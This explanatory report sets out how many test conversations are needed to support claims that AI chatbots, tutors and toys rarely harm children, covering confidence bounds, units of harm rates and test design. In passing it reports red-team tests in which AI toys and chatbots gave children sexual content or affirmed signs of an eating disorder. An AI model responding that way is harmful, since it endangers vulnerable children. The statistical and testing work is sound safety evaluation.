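# What sample sizes justify safety claims for AI products used by children

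## What a claim that harm is rare has to establish

A safety claim for an AI product used by children is a claim about how often the product gives a child a response that it should not give. Whoever makes the claim has to test a sample of conversations and infer from it what will happen in the far larger number that children will have once the product is on sale. The strength of that inference depends on how many conversations were tested, how closely they resembled children's own, how accurately the responses were judged, and what rate of harm counts as low enough.

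### The products and the children who use them

Children use conversational AI in four main kinds of product. General chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, answer questions on almost any subject, and the most popular ones officially require users to be at least 13. Companion apps such as Character.AI offer company, romance or emotional support. Tutoring apps such as Khanmigo help with schoolwork. AI toys put a chatbot inside a plush animal or a small robot, and sellers promote many of them for children as young as three.

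The kinds of AI product overlap. Speaking for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for children, Robbie Torney told a US Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT counts as a companion whenever someone turns to it for emotional support (*Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). A toy may run on a general model whose maker excludes young children. One plush bunny marketed for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Some children use AI without ever choosing an AI product. A teenager in Serbia interviewed in LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) first used AI on Snapchat, where there was nothing extra to install.

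Most American minors now use AI. In March 2026, the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). It found that 86 percent used AI in some form, 24 percent used it daily, 67 percent had used a chatbot, and 38 percent had used an AI learning tool. Estimates of chatbot use vary between surveys. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, found that 90 percent of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 64 percent for ages 13 to 17, based on answers the Pew Research Center collected in autumn 2025.

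The age limit of 13 does not keep younger children out. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 58 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot. In October, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) summarised a separate Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 children, which found that nearly half had, and 36 percent of nine-year-olds. Even two estimates from one organisation in the same year can differ by that much, probably because of question wording and who happened to answer.

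AI use is similarly common among children elsewhere. In Britain, 56 percent of children aged 8 to 17 use AI, according to DIGIT's report of figures from the communications regulator Ofcom. LSE researchers put the share at about seven in ten, based on more than 25,000 children in 17 European countries. In China, more than 60 percent of 8,563 school pupils surveyed in 2025 had used AI, according to Huxiu's *AI，正在替你“养”孩子* (2026). The available figures for AI toys describe sales more than users. Huxiu put the Chinese market at 29 billion yuan in 2025, and campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site in November 2026.

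### Who makes safety claims

Companies base safety claims on their own data. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI called conversations that raise safety concerns, such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, "extremely rare". Companies also claim to have fixed particular faults. Alilo announced a "rigorous and detailed review" after the US consumer group PIRG drew sexually explicit answers from its talking bunny in 2025. Daily Voice reported that PIRG got explicit answers again when it retested the bunny in 2026. Meta said it had fixed failures that Common Sense Media found in its chatbot, Meta AI, but Torney testified that colleagues were still eliciting dangerous replies four days before the hearing.

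Without access to the companies' logs, outside testers pose as children, or have a second AI model do so, and grade the responses. The failures they find are far from "extremely rare". KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports failing grades for 47 percent of 1,144 conversations with 11 apps. KORA built its conversations around 26 known risks, so this figure doesn't estimate how often children get a bad response. A company's very low figure and a tester's very high one can therefore both be correct.

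Certifiers use evidence to decide whether to approve a product. Common Sense Media advised against AI toys for children under five and urged "extreme caution" for ages 6 to 13 (Klein, 2026, *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*). Retailers have taken on a similar role. In November 2026, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay not to sell chatbot toys until independent testing shows they are safe. Amazon then removed a number of AI toys and said that brands must get approval in advance and meet additional safety and privacy requirements (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). eBay also removed AI toys for children, according to the campaign group Fairplay (Verghese, 2026, *Breaking News*). Rachel Franz, a program director at Fairplay, said it remained unclear how Amazon would approve toys in future. Someone has to decide how much testing is enough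 when a toy maker brings a retailer a test report.

### One clean test of 1,000 conversations

Suppose a company that sells an AI tutor for ten-year-olds announces that it found no harmful output in 1,000 test conversations. This is a natural kind of claim to make, but it is harder to interpret than it looks.

A *harmful output* is a response that meets a written definition of what the product must not say to a child of a given age. The company has to write this definition before the test; otherwise it can see an awkward response and decide that it was acceptable. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful outputs, or of conversations or children affected by them, divided by a stated total. The 1,000 conversations are the *sample*, the part that the company examined to learn about the whole. A *grader*, either a person or an AI model, labelled each response harmful or acceptable. The *test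 distribution* is the mix of subjects, conversation lengths, and children's ages and moods in the evaluation. It may not match the *real-use distribution*, the mix in children's actual conversations with the tutor.

The tutor's harm rate was zero in the sample, but its true rate may be higher, since another 1,000 conversations might have contained a harmful one. Statisticians account for this chance variation with an *upper confidence bound*, the highest harm rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence, commonly 95 percent. The percentage describes the method. If many testers each ran a fresh test and computed a bound this way, no more than about 5 in 100 would get a bound below the true rate. A test that finds no harm leaves the bound above zero, however large the test, but the bound falls as the number of independent conversations grows. A shortcut called the rule of three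 approximates the bound.

"None was found" describes only a finished test, and it can be true even if the test was tiny or badly designed. "The harm rate is below 1 in 1,000 conversations" also covers conversations that nobody has read. To support that claim, the company needs a limit, a unit, a confidence level, and a sample with a known relationship to the conversations children have.

Claiming that a product is safe goes further than claiming that harm is rare, and no number of clean conversations can establish it alone. Somebody also has to judge that the limit on the rate of harm is acceptable for the harm in question. Parents might accept a rate of rude words that they would never accept for encouragement to self-harm. Some harms also can't be seen in any single response. PIRG found that two toys, the Curio Grok rocket and a robotic pet from Ropet, listened to nearby conversations whenever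 they were on, which no one grading transcripts would notice. KORA acknowledges that its short conversations miss attachment that builds over weeks.

The tutor may also change when the company updates the model behind it. Evidence from before launch then needs support from *post-market surveillance*, which means collecting evidence of harm after a product is on sale. Waiting for complaints is a weak form of surveillance. In Common Sense Media's survey, only 33 percent of children who said a chatbot had shown or told them something not OK for their age had told a trusted adult.

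### Why a small rate can still be a large number

Suppose the tutor's true harm rate is 1 in 10,000 conversations, which people would ordinarily call rare. If children have a million conversations with the tutor each day, about 100 of those conversations will be harmful.

The company's test would probably have missed this. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, most samples of 1,000 conversations contain no harmful output, so the clean result is consistent with 100 harmful conversations a day. A parent who reads the announcement cannot tell whether the tutor's rate of harm is this high or a hundred times lower.

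In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which Cyber Daily put at roughly 1.2 million people. The estimate covers users of all ages, and it concerns what they wrote, not what ChatGPT replied. But a bad reply in any of those conversations could do serious damage, and even a failure rate that sounds negligible would affect many people.

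### Five ways the claim can fail

Five things can defeat the company's inference from its 1,000 conversations: the wrong unit, too few trials, grading errors, dependent data and unrepresentative tests.

The *unit of analysis* is whatever the company counts: a message, a conversation, a child, or a child over a period of use. Our invented company counted conversations. A parent is more likely to care about one child over a school year, and a child who has hundreds of conversations has hundreds of chances to encounter a harmful one. In addition to its estimate of 0.15 percent of weekly users, OpenAI reported that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, under a slightly wider definition. Someone who wanted a smaller number could quote the figure for messages. In Common Sense Media's survey, 17 percent of chatbot users said that a chatbot had at some point said or shown them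 something not OK for their age. That figure covers each child's whole history of use and relies on the child's own judgement, so the rate per message could still be very low.

The most obvious weakness is having too few trials. A thousand conversations may be enough to support a loose limit on the harm rate but nearly useless for supporting one a hundred times stricter. The announcement gives no limit. A retailer that approved the tutor anyway would risk *false certification*, or passing a product whose true harm rate is above the claimed limit.

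The company knows only that its grader flagged nothing. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and a grader with low sensitivity can make an unsafe product look safe. (Its *specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs it leaves unflagged.) Torney's testimony includes an exchange that a grader could easily misjudge. A tester using the account of a 14-year-old praised a laxative and spoke of recommending it to friends. Meta AI replied that it was nice to share this, and added that what works for one person might not work for another. The reply is bland on its own, but Common Sense Media classed it as dangerous given the child's age and the signs of an eating disorder.

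The 1,000 conversations may not be 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. If the company ran twenty scripts fifty times each, it learned a good deal about those twenty situations but little about any others. Statisticians call this *clustering*, meaning that results from the same child, conversation or prompt template tend to resemble each other. Real use is also clustered, because *heavy users*, children who use a product many times more than is typical, send a large share of all messages. In Common Sense Media's survey, 24 percent of children used AI daily and 13 percent less than once a month, so a random sample of conversations would come mostly from frequent users. Those children are not typical, since 27 percent of daily users would take a question about their health or body to a chatbot before any person, compared with 12 percent of all children surveyed.

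Finally, the test may not resemble how children use the product. An AI tutor that handles fractions well may respond badly when a ten-year-old mentions that nobody at school likes her, and 37 percent of the children who use AI have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Conversations may also run longer than the test, and the filters on two of PIRG's toys grew less reliable as conversations went on. Results also depend on what the model has been told about the user. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that scores rose by 26 points on average when KORA's testers told a model that it was talking to a child of a specific age.

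A test can also be harder than ordinary use. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 "challenging" conversations about self-harm and suicide and judged it compliant in 91 percent, according to V2 Radio's *Over 1.2m people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide*. The remaining 9 percent is a failure rate for hard cases, and nobody can convert it into a rate for everyday conversations without knowing how often hard cases come up. Herlin writes that only the AI companies can see how often they do, and she asks the companies to share anonymised data on how children use their products.

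## Choosing the rate: per message, per conversation or per child

The company with the AI tutor needs to choose what to count, and how much of it to allow, before it tests anything. If it tests first, it can pick whichever unit gives the smallest number. How large the test should be also depends on both choices.

### Four rates from the same transcripts

The *message rate* is the share of the product's responses that are harmful. The *conversation rate* is the share of conversations that contain at least one harmful response. The *child rate* is the share of children who received at least one harmful response in a stated period, such as a school year. The *child-year rate* is the number of harmful responses per child-year of use, where two children who each use the product for six months make one child-year. This rate can be higher than one because it counts every harmful response.

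Suppose 100 children use the tutor for a month. Each has ten conversations, and the tutor responds ten times in each, which makes 10,000 responses. Five responses are harmful, all in one conversation with one child. The message rate is 0.05 percent, the conversation rate is 0.1 percent, and the child rate for the month is 1 percent. The 100 months of use add up to a little over eight child-years, so the rate is also 0.6 harmful responses per child-year. All four rates are correct, but parents would probably rather know the child rate than the message rate, which the company would probably prefer to publish.

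Even a message rate can be ambiguous. Half the messages in a chat come from the child, so a company that divides the chatbot's harmful messages by all messages, instead of by the chatbot's alone, halves its rate. If the company counts harmful messages from both sides, or uses a program that scores whole chats, the rate partly measures the users. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real chatbot conversations, users' messages had higher average toxicity scores than the chatbots' replies (0.0252 against 0.0168).

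Conversations have no natural end, and a child can return to the same chat for weeks. If the company splits long chats into shorter ones, most of the resulting conversations are harmless, so the rate of harm per conversation usually falls even though no child has had a better experience.

Some risks are visible only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who show subtle signs of harmful intent in one conversation and make a related request in another, where the request looks harmless on its own. A grader who reads one conversation at a time could pass both. To catch the problem, the grader has to read all of a child's conversations together.

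Some safeguards also work per account. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, covers more than 4,000 prompts. The testers also discussed suicide, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent got an alert. For the alerts, the sample size is the number of accounts, however many prompts the testers sent. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI objected that alerts can take hours to become active and that most of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media, whose institute ran the test, replied that some accounts had had enough time, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Settling the dispute would require the history of each account.

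### From one message to a year of use

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the tutor's responses is harmful, and a child sends it 20 messages a day for a year. The child gets 7,300 responses, and on average 0.73 of them are harmful.

Finding the chance that the child gets at least one takes another step. Let p be the chance that any one response is harmful, so the chance that it is harmless is 1 − p. If responses are independent, meaning that one harmful response makes another neither more nor less likely, then the chance that all of m responses are harmless is (1 − p)^m. The chance of at least one harmful response is therefore

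1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.0001 and m = 7,300, this comes to 52 percent. A tutor that responds acceptably to 99.99 percent of messages would give about half of these children at least one harmful response within a year.

| Message rate | Expected harmful responses per child in a year | Chance of at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.3 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.73 | 52% |
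| 1 in 100,000 | 0.073 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0073 | 0.7% |

To keep the chance below 1 percent, the company would need a message rate below about 1 in 726,000.

These results depend heavily on how much the child uses the product. OpenAI's first report on teen use put the average at under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to Geo News. That is enough time for 20 messages only if each exchange takes 45 seconds or less. At five messages a day, the expected number falls to 0.18 and the chance of at least one falls to 17 percent. Any claim about harm per child must therefore state how much use it covers.

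### The same harm in fewer children

A chatbot's responses are unlikely to be independent of one another. A chatbot responds partly to what it has already written, so a conversation that has gone wrong may well go wrong again. Some children also raise dangerous subjects far more often than others.

The expected number of harmful responses depends only on the message rate and the number of responses, whether or not the harmful ones are connected. At a message rate of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 children who each get 7,300 responses will receive about 7,300 harmful ones in total. If the responses are independent, about 5,200 of the children get at least one, and those children average 1.4 each. If harmful responses always come in runs of ten, only about 700 children get any, but they average more than ten each. If only 500 lonely or distressed children are at risk, those 500 average nearly 15 each.

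In the case of the 500, the company could truthfully say that 95 percent of children never received a harmful response. If the harmful responses are rude words, it may even be better for a few children to receive most of them than for many children to receive one each. But if they encourage a child to starve or self-harm, 15 responses to one child in distress are probably worse than one each to 15 children who weren't thinking about it.

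The share of children affected can't exceed the expected number per child, so in this example it could be almost anything up to 73 percent. A company that knows only its message rate can calculate the expected number but not the share, which the independence formula will usually overestimate. Measuring both from the records of individual children is safer.

### OpenAI's estimates for users and messages

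OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has estimates in two units for three kinds of situation.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures describe what users wrote, not how well ChatGPT replied. The two suicide figures are defined differently because only the share of messages covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people show more than one kind of distress, so adding up the rows would count them more than once.

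The two figures for psychosis and mania share a definition, so comparing them makes some sense. If the signs were scattered at random over messages and users sent an average of seven messages a week, signs in 0.01 percent of messages would mean signs in 0.07 percent of users. If the average is higher than seven, the signs must be clustered, with several coming from the same person, as one would expect with an illness. But OpenAI rounded the figures so heavily that the true threshold could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 messages.

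A weekly rate is also hard to convert into a yearly one. If 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT every week show signs of suicidal planning in any given week, the yearly share could range from 0.15 percent, if they are the same people each week, to nearly 8 percent, if they are different people each week.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses OpenAI's weekly figure to estimate the monthly number of such conversations on the main AI platforms in the US. The paper acknowledges that one user may have several of these conversations and that the method may count a conversation repeatedly if it lasts more than a week. The estimate also depends on users of other chatbots resembling OpenAI's, and Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026.

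OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed. In May 2026 it described further safeguards and reported better test results, but it gave no new prevalence figures. ChatGPT's user base has grown since the estimates came out, from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 (ABC7 News, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*) to 1.2 billion users a year later (OpenAI, *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*).

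### Four prompts and 1,640 responses

A published result that mixes units can be impossible to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 description of the model and its tests. Anthropic tried 328 adversarial prompts, and the responses to four of them scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 percent, and the true rate per prompt could plausibly be between 0.33 and 3.09 percent.

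But Anthropic sampled five responses to every prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the model card does not give the number of bad responses. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts drew between 4 and 20 of them, so the message rate on this set of prompts was between 0.24 and 1.2 percent. The low end, a fifth of the rate per prompt, would require exactly one bad response to each flagged prompt. That is unlikely, because about half of the responses to one of those prompts were bad, according to the model card.

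The missing number matters more for a claim about real use because, as Kaur points out, people who use a chatbot receive responses. The problem is common. In nine public documents from frontier AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

Kaur also warns against overcounting trials when a tester adapts to the model. An expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. By the same reasoning, a tester who poses as a lonely 12-year-old in one long chat has tested one conversation, even if the transcript contains 200 responses.

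### The rate over all use and the rate in a risky situation

The *overall rate* is the failure rate across all use. A *conditional rate* is the failure rate in a particular risky situation, such as when a child writes about self-harm. Suppose children have a million conversations a day with the tutor, and 1,000 of them touch on self-harm. The tutor handles 100 of those badly and makes no mistakes elsewhere. Its overall rate is 1 in 10,000 conversations, but its conditional rate is 1 in 10. A mother who knows that her son is depressed needs the conditional rate, because the overall rate is a thousand times lower than the risk he faces when he brings up self-harm.

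The overall failure rate is the rate at which a risky situation comes up multiplied by the rate at which the tutor fails in it. If self-harm comes up in 1 conversation in 1,000 and the tutor fails in 1 in 10 of those, it fails this way in 1 in 10,000 of all conversations. This calculation works only if both rates use the same unit, the same definition of the risky situation and the same population. It also leaves out harm from conversations that nobody classed as risky. If the tutor said something sexual in 1 ordinary lesson in 20,000, that would add about 50 harmful conversations a day at a million lessons a day.

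Conditional rates are easy to misread, as news coverage of OpenAI's estimates shows. ABC7 News reported that OpenAI trains its tools to direct people to crisis helplines but "admits this doesn't happen 9% of the time". The 9% figure appears to come from GPT-5's 91% score on deliberately hard conversations, and OpenAI warned that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. The score also measured compliance with OpenAI's desired behaviour in general, which involves more than mentioning a helpline.

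Taking 9 percent of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week is not a sound way to estimate how many get a bad response. The result, 108,000 people a week, could be too high because most real conversations about suicide are probably easier to handle than the ones in the test, so the failure rate per conversation may be far below 9 percent. It could also be too low, because someone who has several such conversations in a week has several chances of a bad response. OpenAI's figures don't show which error is larger. Multiplying 9 percent by the 0.05 percent of messages, which gives 1 in 22,000 messages, is no better because the test scored conversations.

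People can also misread how often a risky situation comes up. McClain and colleagues found that 12 percent of American teens have gotten emotional support from a chatbot at least once. The share of teens' chatbot conversations that involve emotional support is surely much smaller, so multiplying 12 percent by a failure rate per conversation would greatly overstate the overall failure rate.

### Setting the limit

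One way to set a limit is to start from the harm that people would tolerate in a year and work back to a rate:

limit per message = harmful responses tolerated per year ÷ (number of children × messages per child per year)

Suppose 100,000 children use the tutor and each sends 7,300 messages a year, for a total of 730 million. If a regulator would tolerate 10,000 rude remarks a year, or one for every ten children, the limit is 1 in 73,000 messages. If it would tolerate one response a year that encourages self-harm, the limit for that harm is 1 in 730 million.

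Rude remarks and encouragements to self-harm need separate limits because they differ so much in severity. Under a combined limit of 10,001 harmful responses, the tutor could pass even if it encouraged self-harm thousands of times.

The number of children also matters. If the tutor spreads to a million children and its message rate stays the same, the expected harm grows tenfold, and a limit based on 100,000 children is out of date. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that total harm can rise even while a product improves, if the number of people exposed grows faster than the harm per exposure falls. But limiting total harm isn't enough. A toy with 500 owners could stay within a limit of ten grave harms a year while harming 1 child in 50. A sensible standard would limit both the risk to each child and the total harm.

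Severity also affects how sure a regulator should be that a product meets the limit. Kaur offers a rule based on the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from needlessly delaying a safe one. If that ratio is 100, release makes sense only when the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. If the odds start out even, a test would have to reduce them a hundredfold. A company that was already ten-to-one confident that its product was safe would need only a tenfold reduction, which is a good reason not to let the company choose the starting odds. Someone still has to decide which harm rate counts as unsafe, because the rule doesn't set that limit.

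### Whether grave harms should have a number

Many people will recoil from setting a tolerable number of responses that encourage a child to self-harm. Such a number can look like permission, and a company might cite it in its defence after a child was hurt. It also gives the company a reason to narrow its definition of harm. Kaur stresses that the harm rate depends on the scoring rule, so a company that stops counting borderline responses will lower its rate without changing the product. The limit may also be so low that no test can check it. For harms that rare, Kaur argues that the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence.

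But any chatbot that writes its own responses probably has some rate of grave failure, even if the retailer refuses to name an acceptable one. A retailer that approves a chatbot after 1,000 clean conversations has accepted whatever rate such a test would usually miss. A written limit lets other people see what the retailer accepted and object to it. It also gives the retailer grounds to reject a test as too small, which "zero tolerance" does not, because every clean test appears to meet that standard, even one of ten conversations.

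The case for a numerical limit seems stronger, as long as it is used only to decide whether a product may go on sale. A company whose product meets the limit should still have to investigate and fix every grave failure it learns of.

The limit can also apply to the conditional rate, since testers can create risky situations on purpose. Suppose 1 in 2,000 of children's messages to the tutor shows signs of suicidal thinking, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. Suppose also that the tutor encourages self-harm only in response to those messages. The limit of 1 in 730 million messages then becomes 1 in 365,000 risky messages, and checking it would still take a very large test.

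## How many conversations are needed when no harm is found

Once the company has chosen a unit and a limit, it can calculate the size of its test before testing begins. To claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the tutor's conversations contain a harmful output, it needs about 3,000 conversations, all of them clean. The 1,000 clean conversations in its announcement are too few to support that claim.

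### The bound after a clean test

If the tutor's true harm rate per conversation is p and conversations are independent, the chance that n conversations are all free of harm is (1 − p)^n. A tutor that causes harm in 1 conversation in 100 would get through 1,000 conversations without harm only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the company can rule out that rate after 1,000 harm-free conversations. It can't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, because a tutor with that rate would produce the same result 37 percent of the time.

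The upper confidence bound lies between these rates, at the point where a clean test would happen exactly 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 conversations the bound is 0.299 percent, or about 1 in 334.

The rule of three comes from taking logarithms of both sides of the equation, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* It works well even for small samples: with 20 patients it gives 15 percent, and the exact bound is 14 percent.

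Surgeons had the same problem as the tutor's maker. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series.

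The usual "plus or minus" margin of error doesn't help when a test finds no harm, because its width depends on the observed rate and is zero when that rate is zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) recommends exact binomial calculations whenever harmful events are few or absent.

All of this holds only if the conversations are independent and drawn at random from children's real use, and the grader makes no mistakes. If these conditions fail, the company usually needs a larger test.

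### Sample sizes for four limits

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean conversations that a limit requires: ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Limit on the harm rate | Clean conversations for 95% confidence | Clean conversations for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

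A limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many conversations, but going from 95 to 99 percent confidence requires only about 50 percent more. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a product meets the limit of 1 in 365,000 risky messages, which came from tolerating one encouragement to self-harm a year, would take about 1.1 million clean responses.

Current child-safety tests are much smaller. *CAREBench* (2026) has 500 prompts across twelve categories of risk to children. If a model handled all 500 acceptably, the upper bound on its harm rate would be 0.6 percent. If the prompts are evenly divided, each category has about 42, and the bound for a single category would be about 7 percent. Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches to assess Google's AI search. Even if every result had been acceptable, that would be slightly too few to support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

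These tests are still large enough to expose common failures, because it takes far less evidence to show that harm is common than to show that it is rare. *CAREBench* found failure rates between 2 and 58 percent in seven models, and a rate of 58 percent can be detected without thousands of prompts.

The number of conversations needed also depends on whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. The table uses one-sided bounds, which put the whole 5 percent chance of error on underestimating the harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses two-sided bounds, which split the chance of error between a lower and an upper bound. At 95 percent confidence, the two-sided upper bound after n conversations with no harm found is about 3.7/n, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,688 conversations.

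### When the test finds some harm

Suppose the company finds one harmful conversation in its 1,000. It can compute an exact bound by the same reasoning, using the method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Instead of asking which harm rate would produce no harmful conversations 5 percent of the time, it asks which rate would produce one or fewer. In general, after x harmful conversations, the bound is the p that solves

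P(x or fewer harmful conversations in n) = 0.05

For rare harms, the upper bound on the harm rate is close to a fixed number divided by n, the number of conversations. The fixed number is 3.00 for no harmful conversations, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. One harmful conversation in 1,000 therefore gives a bound of about 0.47 percent, and two give about 0.63 percent. With one harmful conversation, the true rate could be more than four times as high as the limit of 1 in 1,000, even though the observed rate is 0.1 percent.

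*PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, shows how to report such results. Human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, or 3.6 percent, with an exact two-sided interval from 1.9 to 6.1 percent. For the Claude models alone, they found 3 in 90, which is almost the same rate, but the smaller sample widens the interval to between 0.7 and 9.4 percent.

A bound also applies only to the product as it was configured for the test. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's responses to a single prompt at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random the responses are. They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. If a company tests its tutor at one temperature and sells it at another, the bound doesn't apply to the tutor it sells.

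### The maker's risk

A zero-failure test protects children from a bad tutor, but it also rejects many good ones. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 conversations and the tutor's true rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit. The tutor has a 74 percent chance of getting through 2,995 conversations without a failure, so the test would reject about a quarter of such tutors.

Engineers call this the *producer's risk*. ASTM's life-testing standard, *E2696 21*, defines it as the probability that a sampling plan rejects a batch of acceptable quality. The *consumer's risk* is the probability of accepting a bad batch, which for the tutor is false certification. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes test plans that fix both risks in advance. Engineers usually lower the producer's risk without raising the consumer's by testing more units and allowing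 a few failures. NIST's *Lognormal or Weibull tests* describes such a plan for microchips, in which testers stress a number of chips for a set time and accept the batch if no more than r fail.

| Harmful conversations allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | if it is 1 in 2,000 | if it is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
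| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 31% | 5% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% | 39% | 5% |

All three plans are equally strict with a tutor whose true rate is at the limit. Allowing a failure gives the company better odds of passing if its tutor is safer than that, but it requires more conversations. The figures for 1 in 2,000 show that a tutor only twice as good as the limit will probably fail under any of these plans. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, the tutor would need a true rate of about 1 in 58,000 with no failures allowed, or 1 in 13,000 with one allowed.

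### Choosing the plan before the results

Each of the three plans has a 5 percent risk of false certification, but only if the company commits to one of them in advance. Suppose it starts with the zero-failure plan, sees one harmful conversation, extends the test to 4,742 conversations, and announces that it passed the one-failure plan. The company has given itself two chances to pass, so if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, its chance of passing is 7.6 percent rather than 5. If it is also willing to extend to 6,294 conversations and allow two failures, the chance rises to 9.4 percent.

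Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that testers who keep adding data and repeating an ordinary significance test until it gives a significant result are certain to get one eventually, even when there is no real effect. A company that kept extending its test this way could pass a tutor whose harm rate was exactly at the limit.

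The company can stop testing early if it uses a method designed for that. Zhou and colleagues treat testing as a series of bets, and *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains the resulting evidence as a bettor's winnings. For the tutor, imagine a bettor who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the harm rate is at least 1 in 1,000. If the bettor expects a rate of 1 in 10,000, each clean conversation multiplies the money by about 1.0009, and each harmful one cuts it to a tenth. If the hypothesis is true, the bets make no money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5 percent.

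The company can therefore check the results after every conversation and stop as soon as the money reaches $20. That takes 3,327 conversations if none is harmful and 5,885 if one is. A tutor with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will need about 4,500 conversations on average and is practically certain to pass eventually. This plan seems better than any of the three fixed plans, provided the company can accept an occasional long test.

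*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound that also stays valid no matter when the tester stops, but it needs far more conversations when the harm rate is near zero. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3.4 million conversations with no harm found.

None of these methods allows the company to choose easy conversations. A tester who looks for difficult ones can't estimate the tutor's average harm rate either. Zhou and colleagues note that testers often build suites of only 10 to 50 cases and choose new cases based on earlier results. Testers can use such a suite to prove that the product has a weakness, but not to certify that it is safe.

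### Fixing a failure and testing again

Suppose the company finds three harmful conversations among its 2,995, fixes the tutor's responses to them, and finds no harm when it runs the same conversations again. If the fixes work only for those three conversations, the tutor's harm rate in real use has hardly changed. Even a tutor that fails in 1 conversation in 100 could pass this way after about 30 repairs. The company has used the test conversations to improve the product, so they no longer provide independent evidence about it.

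The company therefore needs fresh conversations for every retest. Even then, repeated attempts raise the chance of false certification. If the repairs leave the true rate at 1 in 1,000, each new test has a 5 percent chance of finding no harm. The chance of at least one pass is 23 percent over five attempts and 40 percent over ten. A retailer that sees only the final report would not know about the earlier tests.

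One remedy is to make each attempt harder to pass than the last. The company could allow a 2.5 percent risk of error on the first attempt, then halve it for each later attempt. With no failures allowed, the first three attempts would need 3,688, 4,380 and 5,073 conversations. The total risk would stay below 5 percent however many times the company tried, but the company must register the plan and report every attempt. Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories, detectable rates, sampling strategy and decision rules before they decide whether to release a model.

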